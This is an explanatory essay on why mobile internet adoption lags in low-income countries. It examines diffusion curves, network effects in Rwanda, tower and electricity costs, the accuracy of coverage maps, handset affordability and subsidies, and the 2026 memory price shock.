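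The order in which people adopt is more informative. If news spread through random meetings, phone owners would have average incomes at every date. *The Adoption of Network Goods* (Björkegren, 2013) reports that phone-owning households in Rwanda consumed 3.5 times as much per person as the average in 2005, but only 1.5 times as much by 2010. Over the same period, the price of the cheapest mainstream handset fell from about $70 to $20. Ownership spread to poorer households when the price fell, as the threshold model predicts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because richer people also know more phone owners, and the early network mainly served towns.

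Björkegren reports that in a 2007 survey, 89% of Rwandans without a phone planned to buy one. Stating a plan doesn't commit anyone to buying, but the result suggests that most of them already knew why they might want a phone. That is harder to reconcile with ignorance being the main obstacle.

Both processes probably operate, in proportions that change over time. Information is likely to matter most when a technology is new or hard to judge. Once most people have seen their neighbours use a phone for years, price and other obstacles are more likely to explain why some still don't have one.

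### How hard it is to estimate the ceiling

Griliches found that the ceiling on adoption of hybrid corn varied widely by region. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted close to 100% of their corn land with hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and unreliable, adoption had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. Griliches called the ceiling "not unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. In the threshold model, the ceiling is likewise the share of people who can buy at the lowest price the technology reaches.

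The next table shows why forecasters usually can't estimate the ceiling from the early part of a curve. Each column is a logistic curve that starts at 1%. One has a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 0.40, and the other has a ceiling of 60% and a slope of 0.41.

| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 18.8% |
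| 10 | 35.5% | 30.6% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 53.4% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 59.1% |

The two curves stay within about 0.1 percentage points of each other for the first six years, but by year 20 their forecasts differ by more than a third of the population. A random survey of 1,000 people in year 5, when the share is about 7%, has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. With one such survey a year, a forecaster could not reliably tell the curves apart until about year 10. Real data are less accurate than that. ITU appears to have revised its figure for internet use in low-income countries by about 7 points, which is more than the 5-point difference between the curves in year 10.

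Far below its ceiling, K, a logistic curve grows almost exponentially. The term that slows growth depends on how close the share of adopters is to K, and at a share of 5% it still has little effect. Curves with very different ceilings can therefore have only slightly different slopes at this stage.

Even when half the curve is known, a forecast can be wrong by more than a decade. The logistic curve is symmetric, so with a ceiling of 100% it takes as long to go from 50% to 90% as from 10% to 50%. American internet use took six years to go from 10% to 50%, so a forecaster using this curve in 2002 would have expected it to reach 90% in 2008, but it did so in about 2020. The same method would have predicted 2003 for South Korea, which reached 90% in 2016. Lowering the American ceiling to 93%, the latest figure for use, moves the forecast only to about 2011. The last groups to adopt were much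 slower than the logistic curve implies, probably because they faced obstacles that early adopters did not.

A curve fitted to late data can put the ceiling too low. A logistic curve fitted to GSMA's worldwide figures for mobile internet use from 2015 to 2025 levels off a little above 60%, barely higher than the latest figure of 59%. Use is more than three times as high in North America as in Sub-Saharan Africa, so 60% is unlikely to be a natural limit for both. The fitted ceiling mostly shows where use would level off if prices, incomes and skills stayed as they are today.

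Adding together regions that start at different times also flattens the slope. If two equally large regions each take 11 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and one starts ten years after the other, their combined curve takes about 17 years. David points out that a national curve for hybrid corn in the United States would look slower than most of the state curves in it, so a reader who judged the seed's quality by the slope would underrate it.

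In the broadest test of the logistic, reported by Comin and Mestieri, researchers fitted the curve to historical data on 115 technologies in many countries. They used measures such as electricity produced per person, which combine how many people use a technology with how much they use it. Of the 3,921 cases in which they could judge the fit, the logistic fitted poorly in 53%, and in 1,098 the ceiling kept rising. This is partly because electricity per person, unlike a share of people, has no natural maximum. S-shaped curves generally fit the share of people who have adopted a technology well after the fact, but that doesn't show that the same formula could have predicted the ceiling early on.

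### A phone is worth more when other people have one

Both models so far leave out the network effect, in which each new user makes a product more valuable to other users. A phone, for example, is useless to someone who has nobody to call, and becomes more useful as more people get one.

Suppose that in the invented population θ is no longer fixed at 20% of monthly income but rises with the share of people who already own a phone, from 8% when nobody does to 32% when everybody does. At a price of $30 nothing changes, because half the population owns a phone and θ is still 20%. At $20, 69% of people would buy if θ stayed at 20%. But once 69% own phones, θ rises to about 25%, which brings in more buyers, who raise θ again, until ownership settles at 82%. At $54 the same feedback lowers ownership, and only 4% end up with a phone, compared with 23% when θ was fixed.

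Network effects therefore make the S steeper. They also make adoption look contagious, because people buy after their friends do, even when everyone is fully informed from the start. They are also a reason, apart from poverty, to subsidize adoption. Buyers weigh the price against their own benefit and ignore the benefit to the people who can now call them, so too few people buy.

The effect is hard to measure. Two friends may buy phones in the same month because one wants to call the other, or because they earn similar wages and an operator has just built a mast nearby. Björkegren's study of Rwanda avoids much of this problem by using what people paid for their calls.

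The data consist of 5.3 billion calls, text messages and other transactions between January 2005 and May 2009 from an operator with over 88% of the Rwandan market. The number of subscribers grew from about 300,000 to 1.5 million in that time. The records show which accounts called each other, for how long, and through which masts, so they reveal who each person wanted to talk to and when each of those contacts joined.

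The method has three steps:

- Estimate what each contact is worth. Callers pay for their calls, mostly by the second, so a long or frequent call shows that the caller values that contact at least at the cost of the call. Changes in prices and coverage show how much calling falls when it becomes more expensive or less convenient.
- Estimate how people decide when to buy. Someone who bought a handset in March could have bought it in January or waited until May. The choice of March puts limits on how much the person valued two more months on the network compared with the fall in the handset price. To separate this from shared tastes, Björkegren uses differences in coverage caused by Rwanda's hills and electricity lines, and a government programme that gave some people's contacts cheap handsets.
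- Simulate a different policy. The model changes a tax or a mast, lets each person choose a new date to buy, then lets everyone respond to everyone else's new dates, and repeats this until nobody wants to change.

The published version of *The Adoption of Network Goods* (2019) applies this to taxes and rural coverage. Taxes on phones cost Rwandan society up to 3.12 times the revenue they raised. The cost is so high because a tax that stops one person from buying a phone also makes phones less useful to that person's contacts, some of whom then delay buying too. Moving the tax from handsets to calls would have raised the benefit to poorer users, net of what they paid, by at least 26%. Requiring the operator to serve rural areas reduced its profits but left the country better off overall.

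The model behind the Rwandan results leaves out learning from other people, so it cannot show how much of the diffusion was contagion. It also leaves out shared handsets, although 55% of owners regularly let other people use theirs. It deals mostly with voice calls to family and friends in one very poor country, and network effects may be much weaker for someone who mainly wants a phone to read the news or watch videos.

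In 2008 the Rwandan government subsidised handsets for people in selected rural areas, equal in number to 8% of all the phones in the country. Björkegren and Karaca (2022), in *Network adoption subsidies*, found that 85% of the accounts with subsidised handsets mostly used a rural mast, so most of the phones had stayed in rural areas. People used them as much as phones bought at full price. This is good evidence for the threshold model, because people who had not bought a phone for lack of interest would probably have made fewer calls.

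People who are given a phone may not keep it. *The economic impact of mobile phone ownership*, by Roessler, Carroll and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Tanzania in which women received smartphones. Consumption per person in their households rose by 20% compared with the control group over thirteen months, but only 34% of the women in the smartphone group still had the handset at the end. Both the contagion model and the threshold model treat adoption as permanent. But where people lose, sell or break phones this quickly, much of the increase in adoption from a one-off subsidy can later disappear.

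A technology can also spread more slowly when its use benefits other people. *Peer Effects and Externalities in Technology Adoption* maps the social networks of sixteen Ugandan villages after the arrival of a mobile platform for reporting problems to the authorities. People's contacts influenced whether they adopted it, but not in every village. The study argues that a technology with large benefits to others can be harder to spread through a network than, say, a better farming method. Villagers whose neighbours already report a broken well get it repaired without sending a message themselves, whereas they would need their own phone to call those neighbours.

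### When it pays to wait

People may also put off buying something they want and can afford because it will soon be cheaper or better. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that expected improvements can delay adoption for this reason, and David gives the condition in a form that is easy to use. A buyer should stop waiting once

benefit per month ≥ interest on the price for a month + fall in the price over the month

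Suppose a handset costs $50, the interest rate is 1% a month and the price is falling by $2 a month. Waiting a month saves $0.50 in interest and $2 on the price, so only people who would get more than $2.50 of benefit a month from the handset should buy now. Someone who would get $2 a month should wait, even though the handset would pay for itself in 25 months. If the price stopped falling, that person should buy at once, since waiting a month would then save only $0.50.

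So a rapid fall in prices brings the phone within more people's limits, but it also gives them a reason to wait for a lower price. An announcement that a subsidy or a tax cut will start next year can likewise reduce sales this year. Improvements in quality work in the same way, though the reason to wait is weaker if the buyer can upgrade cheaply later.

By the estimates in Björkegren's 2013 draft, people in Rwanda bought mobile phones at about the time when waiting stopped being worthwhile. The typical buyer would have saved an estimated $0.94 on the handset by waiting another two months, but would have given up calls worth about $0.87, or about $1.00 after a rough allowance for text messages. Buying two months earlier would have cost $0.90 more and brought extra calls worth $0.64, or $0.73 with the same allowance.

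These buyers had almost no effect on how fast handset prices fell, because Rwanda is a tiny part of the world market, but buyers as a whole do affect prices. In the model that Paul David and Trond Olsen developed in the 1980s, manufacturers cut their costs as they gain experience from making and selling a product, so early purchases help to produce the lower price that later buyers are waiting for. If too many people wait, the price falls more slowly.

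## Infrastructure: what networks and electricity explain

A phone works only if its owner has a network within range and somewhere to charge the battery. The contagion and threshold models both leave out these requirements. Far more people lack electricity at home than lack a mobile broadband signal.

### What it takes to put a signal in a village

An operator first needs a government licence to use spectrum, a band of radio frequencies. It then needs a tower with a base station, the radio equipment that exchanges signals with nearby phones. A link called backhaul connects the base station to the operator's core network, and the site needs power day and night.

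The base station, backhaul and energy make up more than 90% of the yearly cost of a rural site, according to GSMA. Fibre seldom reaches rural towers, so most use a microwave link for backhaul, which needs a clear line of sight to the next site. Where hills or distance rule that out, the operator must use a satellite, which has cost up to ten times as much. Almost 20% of the people without coverage in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) live where new towers would need satellite backhaul.

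Only a quarter of rural mobile sites in Sub-Saharan Africa run directly on grid electricity. Many of the others burn diesel, which is often stolen and typically costs three to four times as much as grid power in African countries. Energy can account for a third of a network's running costs in places with poor grids. If all of that third is diesel, switching to reliable grid power would cut total running costs by 22% to 25%.

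A rural site can also earn ten times less than an urban one. An operator breaks even when

people within range = monthly cost of the site / (share who use it × monthly revenue per user)

Suppose a tower costs $1,800 a month, 30% of the people in range use it and each user brings in $3 a month. The operator needs 2,000 people in range to cover that cost. If each user could spend only $1.50, it would need 4,000, more than many remote districts have within reach of one tower. If 60% of people used the service at $3 each, 1,000 would be enough. Low use is one reason coverage stops where it does, so anything that brings more people online also makes more towers worth building.

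GSMA estimates that extending mobile broadband in the DRC from 68% of the population to 95% would cost $650 million, or about $22 for each of the roughly 30 million people who would gain a signal. But only one in five people within coverage in Central Africa goes online, so the cost is about $110 per likely user, before fuel and repairs. Almost a third of the new sites would be 100 kilometres or more from the electricity grid. If power lines reached all the new sites, the total would fall to $350 million, not counting the lines themselves.

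In the Pacific Islands, GSMA expects private operators to reach 96% of people with 4G by 2030. Getting from there to 99% would cost another $250 million, and getting from 96% to 100% would cost $800 million, so the last percentage point would cost $550 million. The region has around 13 million people, so that is more than $4,000 for each of the roughly 130,000 people in that last 1%.

A satellite dish costs less than that. Starlink, the largest satellite broadband provider, charges between $190 and $700 for equipment and between $20 and $220 a month. Even at the top of both ranges, five years of service for a household of five costs about $2,800 per person. Few such households could pay this themselves. Across 50 low- and middle-income countries, a Starlink subscription costs 12% of average monthly income, and 26% for the poorest 40% of people. Satellites can also connect directly to ordinary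 phones, but the 11 operators offering this in mid-2025 supported only text messages.

Extending coverage will probably get more expensive. Operators have made most of their recent gains by upgrading old 2G sites, but 55% of the people still without mobile broadband live where there is no mobile infrastructure to upgrade.

### Signal on the map and service in the house

GSMA counts people as covered if they live where the signal is strong enough to use. According to Roodman (2024), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, the firm that maintains GSMA's coverage maps asks operators to separate "strong" signal, above −92 decibels, from "variable" signal, which may be unreliable indoors. Most mobile use is indoors, so a family in a variable area may have to step outside to load a page.

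Phones in range of a tower also share its capacity. If a tower can deliver 60 megabits per second (Mbps) and 20 people are downloading at once, each gets about 3 Mbps, enough for video. With 200 people, each gets about 0.3 Mbps and even simple pages load slowly, although the coverage map looks the same.

Average download speeds in 2024 were over 120 Mbps in high-income countries and under 30 Mbps in the least developed countries, according to GSMA's analysis of Ookla Speedtest results. Average speed is unlikely to be what keeps people offline, since 30 Mbps is enough for almost anything people do on a phone. But the tests come from people who already have a working connection and chose to measure it. The average is also a poor guide to speeds on a crowded tower in the evening or in a village where nobody runs tests. Bottlenecks can also be far from the phone. The American Economic Association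 reported in 2019 that a high-definition film took roughly an hour to download in Kenya and more than ten hours in neighbouring Ethiopia, and pointed to weak overland cables.

A mobile tower without power provides no service, even if the coverage map shows a signal there. In the DRC, 63% of mobile sites stand within a kilometre of the national grid, but just under 40% are connected to it, and those are affected by its power cuts. Some operators now pay specialist energy companies to keep towers running. These companies served 8,600 towers in 2015 and almost 110,000 in 2024.

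People can also lack service because their phone is too old for the local network. By the end of 2024, operators had completed 169 shutdowns of 2G and 3G networks in 75 countries. Worldwide, 3G now covers 75% of people and 4G covers 93%, so someone with a 3G phone can live within "mobile broadband coverage" and have no mobile internet. This is a small problem in Sub-Saharan Africa so far, because 3G is still the main technology there and only South Africa plans to close both older networks.

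Charging is a much bigger one. Just over half of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2023, while mobile broadband covered 90% in 2024. Even if everyone with electricity also had a signal, more than a third of the region's people would have a signal but no electricity. Many of them pay to charge their phones at a shop or a neighbour's house. But a basic phone can last several days on one charge, while a smartphone in regular use needs charging about once a day, so the cost and the walk are a greater burden for people with the kind of phone needed for the internet.

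### Where 5G has reached

5G reaches 59% of the world's people in 2026, according to ITU, but 86% in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. In Africa it reached 15% in 2025, Baburajan K reports. Coverage is much higher when middle-income countries are counted with low-income ones. GSMA put it at 47% for the two groups together in 2024, largely because Indian operators had extended 5G to just over 80% of India's population.

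The lack of 5G explains very little of the usage gap. People can send messages, bank and watch videos over 4G, and can do most of that over 3G. India has one of the widest 5G networks in the developing world, yet close to half its population was in the usage gap in 2024.

### What happened when networks arrived

Places with good networks are usually richer, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a network by comparing them with places that have none. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where connections improved for reasons unrelated to the people living there.

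Between 2009 and 2012, ten undersea cables landed on African coasts and relieved a shortage of international capacity. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, the article on which Roodman later commented, used the dates when the cables arrived. They compared people living within about 560 metres of a national fibre line with people living between there and 11 kilometres away:

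effect = (change near the line) − (change further away)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any national trend that affects both equally. Hjort and Poulsen used surveys from 12 countries and found that the cables raised employment substantially, including among less educated workers.

Roodman re-examined the data and found that much of the result depended on where the study drew its boundary. Most Africans get broadband from mobile towers, which can serve people many kilometres from a fibre line. In one of the surveys, Afrobarometer, 3G coverage in 2014 was higher in the group that was supposed to lack fast internet (69%) than in the group that was supposed to have it (52%). Roodman corrected the locations, restored interviews that a coding error had left out, and compared people within 11 kilometres of the network with people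 between 11 and 22 kilometres away. The table shows the estimated effect on employment in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Survey | Hjort and Poulsen | Roodman, distance from fibre lines | Roodman, distance from network junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Surveys | 4.6 (1.4) | 1.5 (1.4) | 2.3 (1.4) |
| Afrobarometer | 7.7 (3.6) | 3.8 (4.6) | −2.6 (3.4) |
| South African labour force survey | 2.2 (0.8) | −0.4 (1.0) | 0.0 (0.6) |
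| Average | 3.6 (1.2) | 0.4 (0.9) | 0.5 (0.9) |

An estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.9 is consistent with effects ranging from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of about 2.3. That range includes a useful gain in jobs but not the original average of 3.6. The wider zones could dilute a real effect if fast internet helped only firms wired directly to the fibre. Roodman answers that such firms would also hire people who live further away. The wider zones also match the coverage maps much better, so the revised estimates are more credible.

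Roodman also found no clear rise in daily or weekly internet use near the fibre compared with further away. The cables may still have raised use a great deal. If faster service reached both zones through mobile towers, use would have risen in both, and comparing them would not show the increase.

Studies of 3G cover the network that most people use. Bahia, Castells and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Broadband Internet, Poverty and Labor Outcomes in Tanzania*, followed the same households over time and compared those that gained 3G coverage with those that did not. The published version, Bahia, Castells and colleagues (2023), reports that coverage raised household consumption, reduced poverty, and moved people out of farm work and into wage jobs and self-employment. Younger and more skilled men gained the most. Bahia, Castells and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband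 Internet*, matched three rounds of a Nigerian household survey to operators' rollout records. *Determinants and Welfare Impacts of Mobile Internet Adoption in African Countries* summarises the results for both countries as higher consumption, less poverty and better outcomes at work.

The Tanzanian and Nigerian results are weaker evidence of causation than they appear. Operators choose where to build and have good reason to start in districts where incomes are about to rise. Following the same households over time removes fixed differences between districts, but not differences in how fast the districts were already growing. The size of the effects is also puzzling. The studies measure the effect of living within coverage, whether or not a household uses it. If one household in five goes online, the gain among users must be five times the average across all households, unless the others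 benefit too. Three of the Tanzanian study's six authors and four of the Nigerian study's eight worked for GSMA.

These studies measure the effect of a new connection in places that had a poor one or none. Most people now offline live in places that have had a signal for years, so none of the studies tests whether coverage is the main obstacle today.

### How wrong the coverage maps would have to be

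GSMA believes the problem has moved from supply to demand. News Central's *Just 9% of Africans Lack Internet Coverage* (2026) reports GSMA's view that lack of coverage used to be the main barrier in Africa but no longer is. Worldwide, more than 90% of people who do not use mobile internet live in areas with coverage, according to GSMA.

The first objection to this reading is that it suits the operators who supply the data for the coverage maps. Roodman points out that they report this data voluntarily and have an incentive to exaggerate their reach. If many people counted as covered have no usable signal, part of the usage gap is a coverage gap.

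The official figure for coverage in Africa is 92%. Supply would be the larger obstacle only if usable coverage were below 64%, because more than half of the 72% of Africans who do not use mobile internet on their own device would then lack a usable signal. For coverage to be that low, three in ten of the people whom operators count as covered would have to lack a usable signal. With ITU's higher estimate of internet use, 36%, the threshold is 68%.

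Independent measurements can't yet rule out an error of that size everywhere. Roodman compares the operators' maps with Ookla's speed tests for people in the South African labour force survey. Among those within 11 kilometres of a fibre line, 92% lived in areas with strong 3G in 2014 according to the maps, but only 22% lived where someone had recorded a broadband-speed connection in early 2019. A village where nobody ran a test may still have a good signal, so the tests certainly understate access. The maps probably overstate it, so the true share is probably between 22% and 92%.

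Poor 3G matters mainly to the 19% of Africans who have a signal and a device but do not use mobile internet on it, because slow data is not usually why someone lacks even a basic phone. If bad service explained all of that 19%, adding the 8% without coverage would bring the total to 27%, well below the 45% who have a signal but no device. A few people may have decided against buying any phone because the signal at home is so weak, but there would have to be very many of them to make networks the larger obstacle. GSMA is probably right that networks are no longer the main obstacle for the continent as a whole.

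A lack of network coverage clearly still keeps people offline in some places. According to GSMA, only 24% of rural people in the DRC have 3G coverage, so at least three-quarters of them cannot get online at home over a mobile network, whatever devices or skills they have.

GSMA's reading also accounts poorly for electricity. GSMA counts people who have a signal but nowhere to charge a phone in the usage gap, along with people who can't afford a phone or don't want one. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (2026) lists unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy among the things that hold back AI in South Asia. Part of the usage gap is therefore due to a shortage of infrastructure, even where the operators' coverage maps are accurate, and cheaper handsets would not close that part of the gap.

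## Income and the price of a phone

A person with a signal and somewhere to charge a phone still has to buy one. GSMA estimates that about two-thirds of the people in the usage gap own no mobile phone of any kind. To go online, they would have to buy a handset and then keep paying for data. In most countries the handset is now harder to afford than the data, although data costs more in the long run.

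### The price of data and the price of a handset

ITU compares countries by the price of a standard monthly allowance of mobile data. It reports that the median price worldwide in 2026 is 1.2% of national income per head, well below the usual target of 2%. In the least developed countries it is 6.1%.

GSMA tracks the prices of the cheapest plans on sale. In low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), the median price of 1 GB a month was $3.70 in 2024, or 1.3% of monthly GDP per head. The price of 5 GB fell from about 3% of monthly GDP per head in 2020 to 1.8% in 2024. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the price of 1 GB fell below 2% for the first time in 2024. But 20 GB, the average per subscription in high-income countries, cost 14% of monthly GDP per head in the region, and 33% for the poorest 40% of people.

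The cheapest new phone that can use the internet had a median price of $54 in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, or 16% of monthly GDP per head. In Sub-Saharan Africa the price was lower, at $39, but that was 26% of monthly GDP per head, according to TelecomLead.

Over its life, a handset costs less than the data used on it. If a $54 phone lasts three years, it costs $1.50 a month, less than half the price of 1 GB. The owner would spend $133 on data in that time. The handset is still the harder obstacle because the buyer has to pay for it all at once. Someone who can save 10 cents a day needs 18 months to save $54, and a single illness or bad harvest can use up the savings.

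In GSMA's surveys, the price of a handset is the most common reason people give for not using mobile internet. Most people who get an internet-enabled phone, particularly a smartphone, go on to use the internet, which would be unlikely if the price of data were the larger obstacle. GSMA's members sell data, so they have an interest in finding that handsets are the problem. ITU's data prices, which come from outside the industry, support that finding for most of the world but less strongly for the least developed countries, where data costs 6.1% of average income every month. Three years of data there would cost more than two months' income, many times the price of a handset.

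### Why averages hide the problem

In a hypothetical country, five people earn $40, $70, $110, $180 and $600 a month. Their average income is $200, so a $40 phone costs 20% of average monthly income. This is just within the 15 to 20% range at which GSMA considers a handset likely to be affordable. But four of the five people would pay more than 20% of their own monthly income. The phone would cost the middle earner 36% of a month's income and the poorest earner a full month's income.

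The table shows GSMA's estimates for 2024. Each figure is the median price of an entry-level handset as a share of monthly income.

| Region | Everyone | Poorest 40% | Poorest 20% | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 10% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 10% | 28% | 41% | 13% | 8% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 13% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 18% | 35% | 44% | 61% | 11% |
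| Sub-Saharan Africa | 26% | 64% | 87% | 32% | 23% |
| South Asia | 28% | 54% | 68% | 59% | 21% |
| All LMICs | 16% | 36% | 48% | 23% | 12% |

On average, a handset is slightly less affordable in South Asia than in Sub-Saharan Africa. For the poorest fifth, however, it is much less affordable in Sub-Saharan Africa, because incomes there are more unequal. Handsets are least affordable for women where few women have paid work. The figures for women assume that each woman pays out of her own income, so they overstate the difficulty in households that share their money.

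GSMA reports that by the end of 2025, the cost of a phone for the poorest fifth had fallen to 44% of monthly income in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Some of this drop may come from revised income data. GSMA's figure for all LMICs in 2023 fell from 17.9% to 16% between editions, mainly because the International Monetary Fund had revised its GDP figures.

These estimates could understate the burden, because GDP includes company profits and government spending that never reach households as cash, and because handsets tend to cost more in villages than in cities due to transport and middlemen's commissions. They could also overstate it, because GSMA counts only new phones sold by operators and retailers, and many people buy used ones.

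### What makes up the retail price

Components account for 50 to 70% of the cost of a handset, according to GSMA's *Breaking Barriers* (2025). In a cheap 4G phone, memory made up 20 to 25% of the component cost before the recent price rise, and the display about 20%. The processor accounted for 10 to 15%, the circuit board and casing together for another 10 to 15%, and the camera and the mobile radio for about 10% each. Saving on any one part would therefore not have made the phone much cheaper.

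A phone that leaves a Chinese factory at $50 typically sells for $90 to $110 in Africa, TelecomLead reports. The next table uses invented but plausible rates to show how the price can rise that much.

| Step | Added | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Factory price | – | $50.00 |
| Shipping and insurance | $4.00 | $54.00 |
| Import duty of 20% | $10.80 | $64.80 |
| Importer's and shop's margins of 30% | $19.44 | $84.24 |
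| Sales tax of 18% | $15.16 | $99.40 |

Each percentage applies to everything before it, so early costs grow on the way to the shop. Abolishing the $10.80 duty would cut the retail price by about $17 if the importer and the shop kept the same percentage margins. In the same way, each extra dollar at the factory would add $1.84 in the shop. (Traders might keep part of a tax cut, or absorb part of a cost increase.)

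Some governments have cut these taxes for cheaper phones. South Africa removed a 9% tax on them, and Colombia exempts smartphones under $245 from value added tax. Others have tried to avoid import costs by encouraging local production. But most African plants only assemble imported kits, so they still pay for shipping and customs. Their electricity is also expensive, and some have suspended production.

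### Prepaid credit, used phones and instalments

Early mobile contracts usually came with a monthly bill and a credit check, which excluded most people in poor countries. Prepaid credit, which spread in the 1990s, removed both. Customers could buy a dollar's worth of calls when they had the money, and in most countries they could still receive calls for free when they didn't. Operators didn't risk unpaid bills, because customers paid before they called.

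Operators now sell data in the same way, but people who buy little data pay far more per gigabyte. At GSMA's median prices for 2024, 1 GB a month cost $3.70, while 20 GB a month cost about 55 cents per gigabyte.

Prepaid credit made running costs flexible but didn't lower the price of a handset. Traders offered a cheaper option by reselling working phones that people in richer places had replaced. But a used phone may have a worn battery or lack 4G, which are serious drawbacks to buyers. In a typical country in GSMA's 2024 survey, about three-quarters of rural people who owned or planned to get an internet-enabled phone rated long battery life as very important.

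Instalment plans let people buy a phone without paying the full price up front. Few poor buyers have a credit history or anything to pledge, so lenders such as M-Kopa and PayJoy use the phone itself as security. Their software disables most of the phone's functions if the buyer misses a payment and restores them when the buyer pays.

Suppose a lender sells a $54 handset for a $10 deposit and 20 cents a day for 300 days. The buyer pays $70 in total, 30% more than the cash price. For someone who earns $112 a month, paying cash would take 48% of a month's income at once. On the plan, the deposit takes 9% of a month's income and the instalments take about 5% each month.

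Remote locking lets lenders serve people a bank would refuse, but it locks buyers out of their phones in the months when they have the least money. *Breaking Barriers* recommends that governments weigh remote locking carefully and protect consumers. It also suggests that public lenders share the risk of default, which could lower the cost of credit.

### Jio and the fall in Indian data prices

The largest fall in data prices came after Reliance Jio, a new Indian operator, opened its 4G network in September 2016 with free calls and, for the first few months, free data. Rivals had to cut their prices, and several merged or closed. India's telecoms regulator put the average cost of 1 GB at about 269 rupees (more than $4) in 2014 and 12 rupees (less than 20 cents) in 2018.

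The regulator's count of mobile data subscriptions roughly doubled over those four years, from about 280 million to 580 million. That increase overstates the growth in users, because many Indians added a Jio SIM to the one they already had. Nearly all the rise in Indian internet use came after 2018, so either the estimate for that year was too low or most new users came online well after data became cheap.

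A delay would make sense if many people still lacked a suitable phone. Jio's network carried only 4G, so customers with older handsets could not use it. In 2017 Jio released the JioPhone, a push-button 4G phone that ran popular apps, for a refundable deposit of 1,500 rupees (about $23).

India's experience is the best evidence that data prices can hold back internet use on a large scale. But Jio introduced cheap data and cheap handsets within about a year of each other, so we can't tell from India's experience how much cheap data would achieve alone. Most countries also have less to gain from cheaper data today, because 1 GB already costs little more than 1% of average income.

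### What a $30 phone would do

GSMA estimates that a $30 handset could be affordable to almost 1.6 billion more people within mobile broadband coverage, and a $20 handset to about 2.2 billion. It got these figures by applying an income threshold, like the one in the model of handset buying, to people in the usage gap in 197 countries. In the 2024 version, a handset counted as affordable if it cost no more than 20% of monthly income.

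The table compares the 2024 estimates, from *Breaking Barriers*, with the 2025 ones.

| Handset price | Monthly income needed at 20% | Newly affordable, 2024 estimate | Newly affordable, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $250 | 720 million | 750 million |
| $40 | $200 | 980 million | 950 million |
| $30 | $150 | 1.32 billion | 1.59 billion |
| $20 | $100 | 2.06 billion | 2.20 billion |
| $10 | $50 | 2.76 billion | 2.68 billion |

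The estimate for a $30 phone rose by 270 million people in a year. GSMA attributes the increase to revised and improved GDP figures, so it does not mean that 270 million more people had come close to buying a phone.

In the first row, GSMA counts 750 million people in the usage gap who could afford a $50 phone. The median entry-level handset already costs $54, so a $50 phone would be a small price cut in many countries and no cut in others. Some of the 750 million live where phones cost much more than $54, but many must already be able to afford a handset by GSMA's test and still not use mobile internet. The count includes people of all ages, so some are probably young children. Others may lack the skills to use the internet, see little point in it, or have families that object.

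GSMA's estimates for Sub-Saharan Africa are much lower. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, quotes GSMA as saying that a $40 handset could bring 20 million more people online there and a $30 handset 50 million. A $30 phone would therefore reach about 6% of the roughly 800 million people in the region's usage gap, compared with half of those in the usage gap worldwide. Part of the difference may be one of method, since fewer people would come online than could afford a phone. But incomes in the region are also so low that many people can't afford even a $30 phone.

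People would also have to want a $20 or $30 phone. Durability, fast internet, storage and a good camera rank high in GSMA's survey, and manufacturers usually have to cut some of these to reach such a price. Vodacom has sold a $14 phone in South Africa that runs apps such as YouTube on remote servers. This saves on hardware but makes the phone depend on a good connection.

### Who keeps a subsidised phone

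Governments can use subsidies to close the gap between the price of a phone and what people can pay. Cutting the price from $54 to $30 for 1.6 billion people would cost about $38 billion, not counting replacement phones or subsidies for buyers who would have paid full price.

Replacing phones could add a great deal to the cost of a programme that gives them away. If only 34% of recipients still had their phones after a year, as in the Tanzanian trial, a programme giving away $30 phones would spend about $88 for each phone still with its first owner. This is a poor way to get people online, though the money is not all wasted, because women who sold their phones kept the proceeds.

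The Rwandan handset subsidy of 2008 had a better result, since most of the phones stayed in use in rural areas. Those were basic phones, mainly useful for calls, in a country where few people had a phone. The Tanzanian women received smartphones, which are worth more to a thief, a relative or a buyer. A handset that can still be tracked on the network may also no longer be with its original recipient, so the two results may be closer than they look.

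Neither study offered the same phone at several prices to randomly chosen groups. Such a trial would measure how many people buy the phone at $30 or $20, which GSMA's income calculation cannot do.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Every smartphone needs two kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds what the phone is working on, and NAND flash stores apps and photos. AI data centres also need large amounts of both, and their owners pay more, so chip makers have moved production towards data centres. According to IDC, a market research firm, AI orders and long-term contracts now take up about half of the available memory capacity (Baburajan, 2026, *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*).

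In the first quarter of 2026, memory cost more than twice as much as it had two quarters earlier. Its price rose by another 80 to 90% in the second quarter, GSMA reports, citing Counterpoint Research. By October, phone makers were paying about 4.5 times as much for memory as a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Memory prices were still rising, but more slowly. War between the United States and Iran has also raised manufacturers' costs by making oil and transport more expensive, IDC (2026) reports.

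The increase affects cheap phones most, because even a basic smartphone needs enough memory to run its operating system. Baburajan reports Counterpoint's estimate that memory's share of the component cost of low-end smartphones has risen from 20% to 54% since the third quarter of 2025. If the other parts still cost $80 of every original $100, memory must have risen from $20 to about $94, and the total from $100 to about $174. Memory would then cost about 4.7 times as much as before, which is close to IDC's figure.

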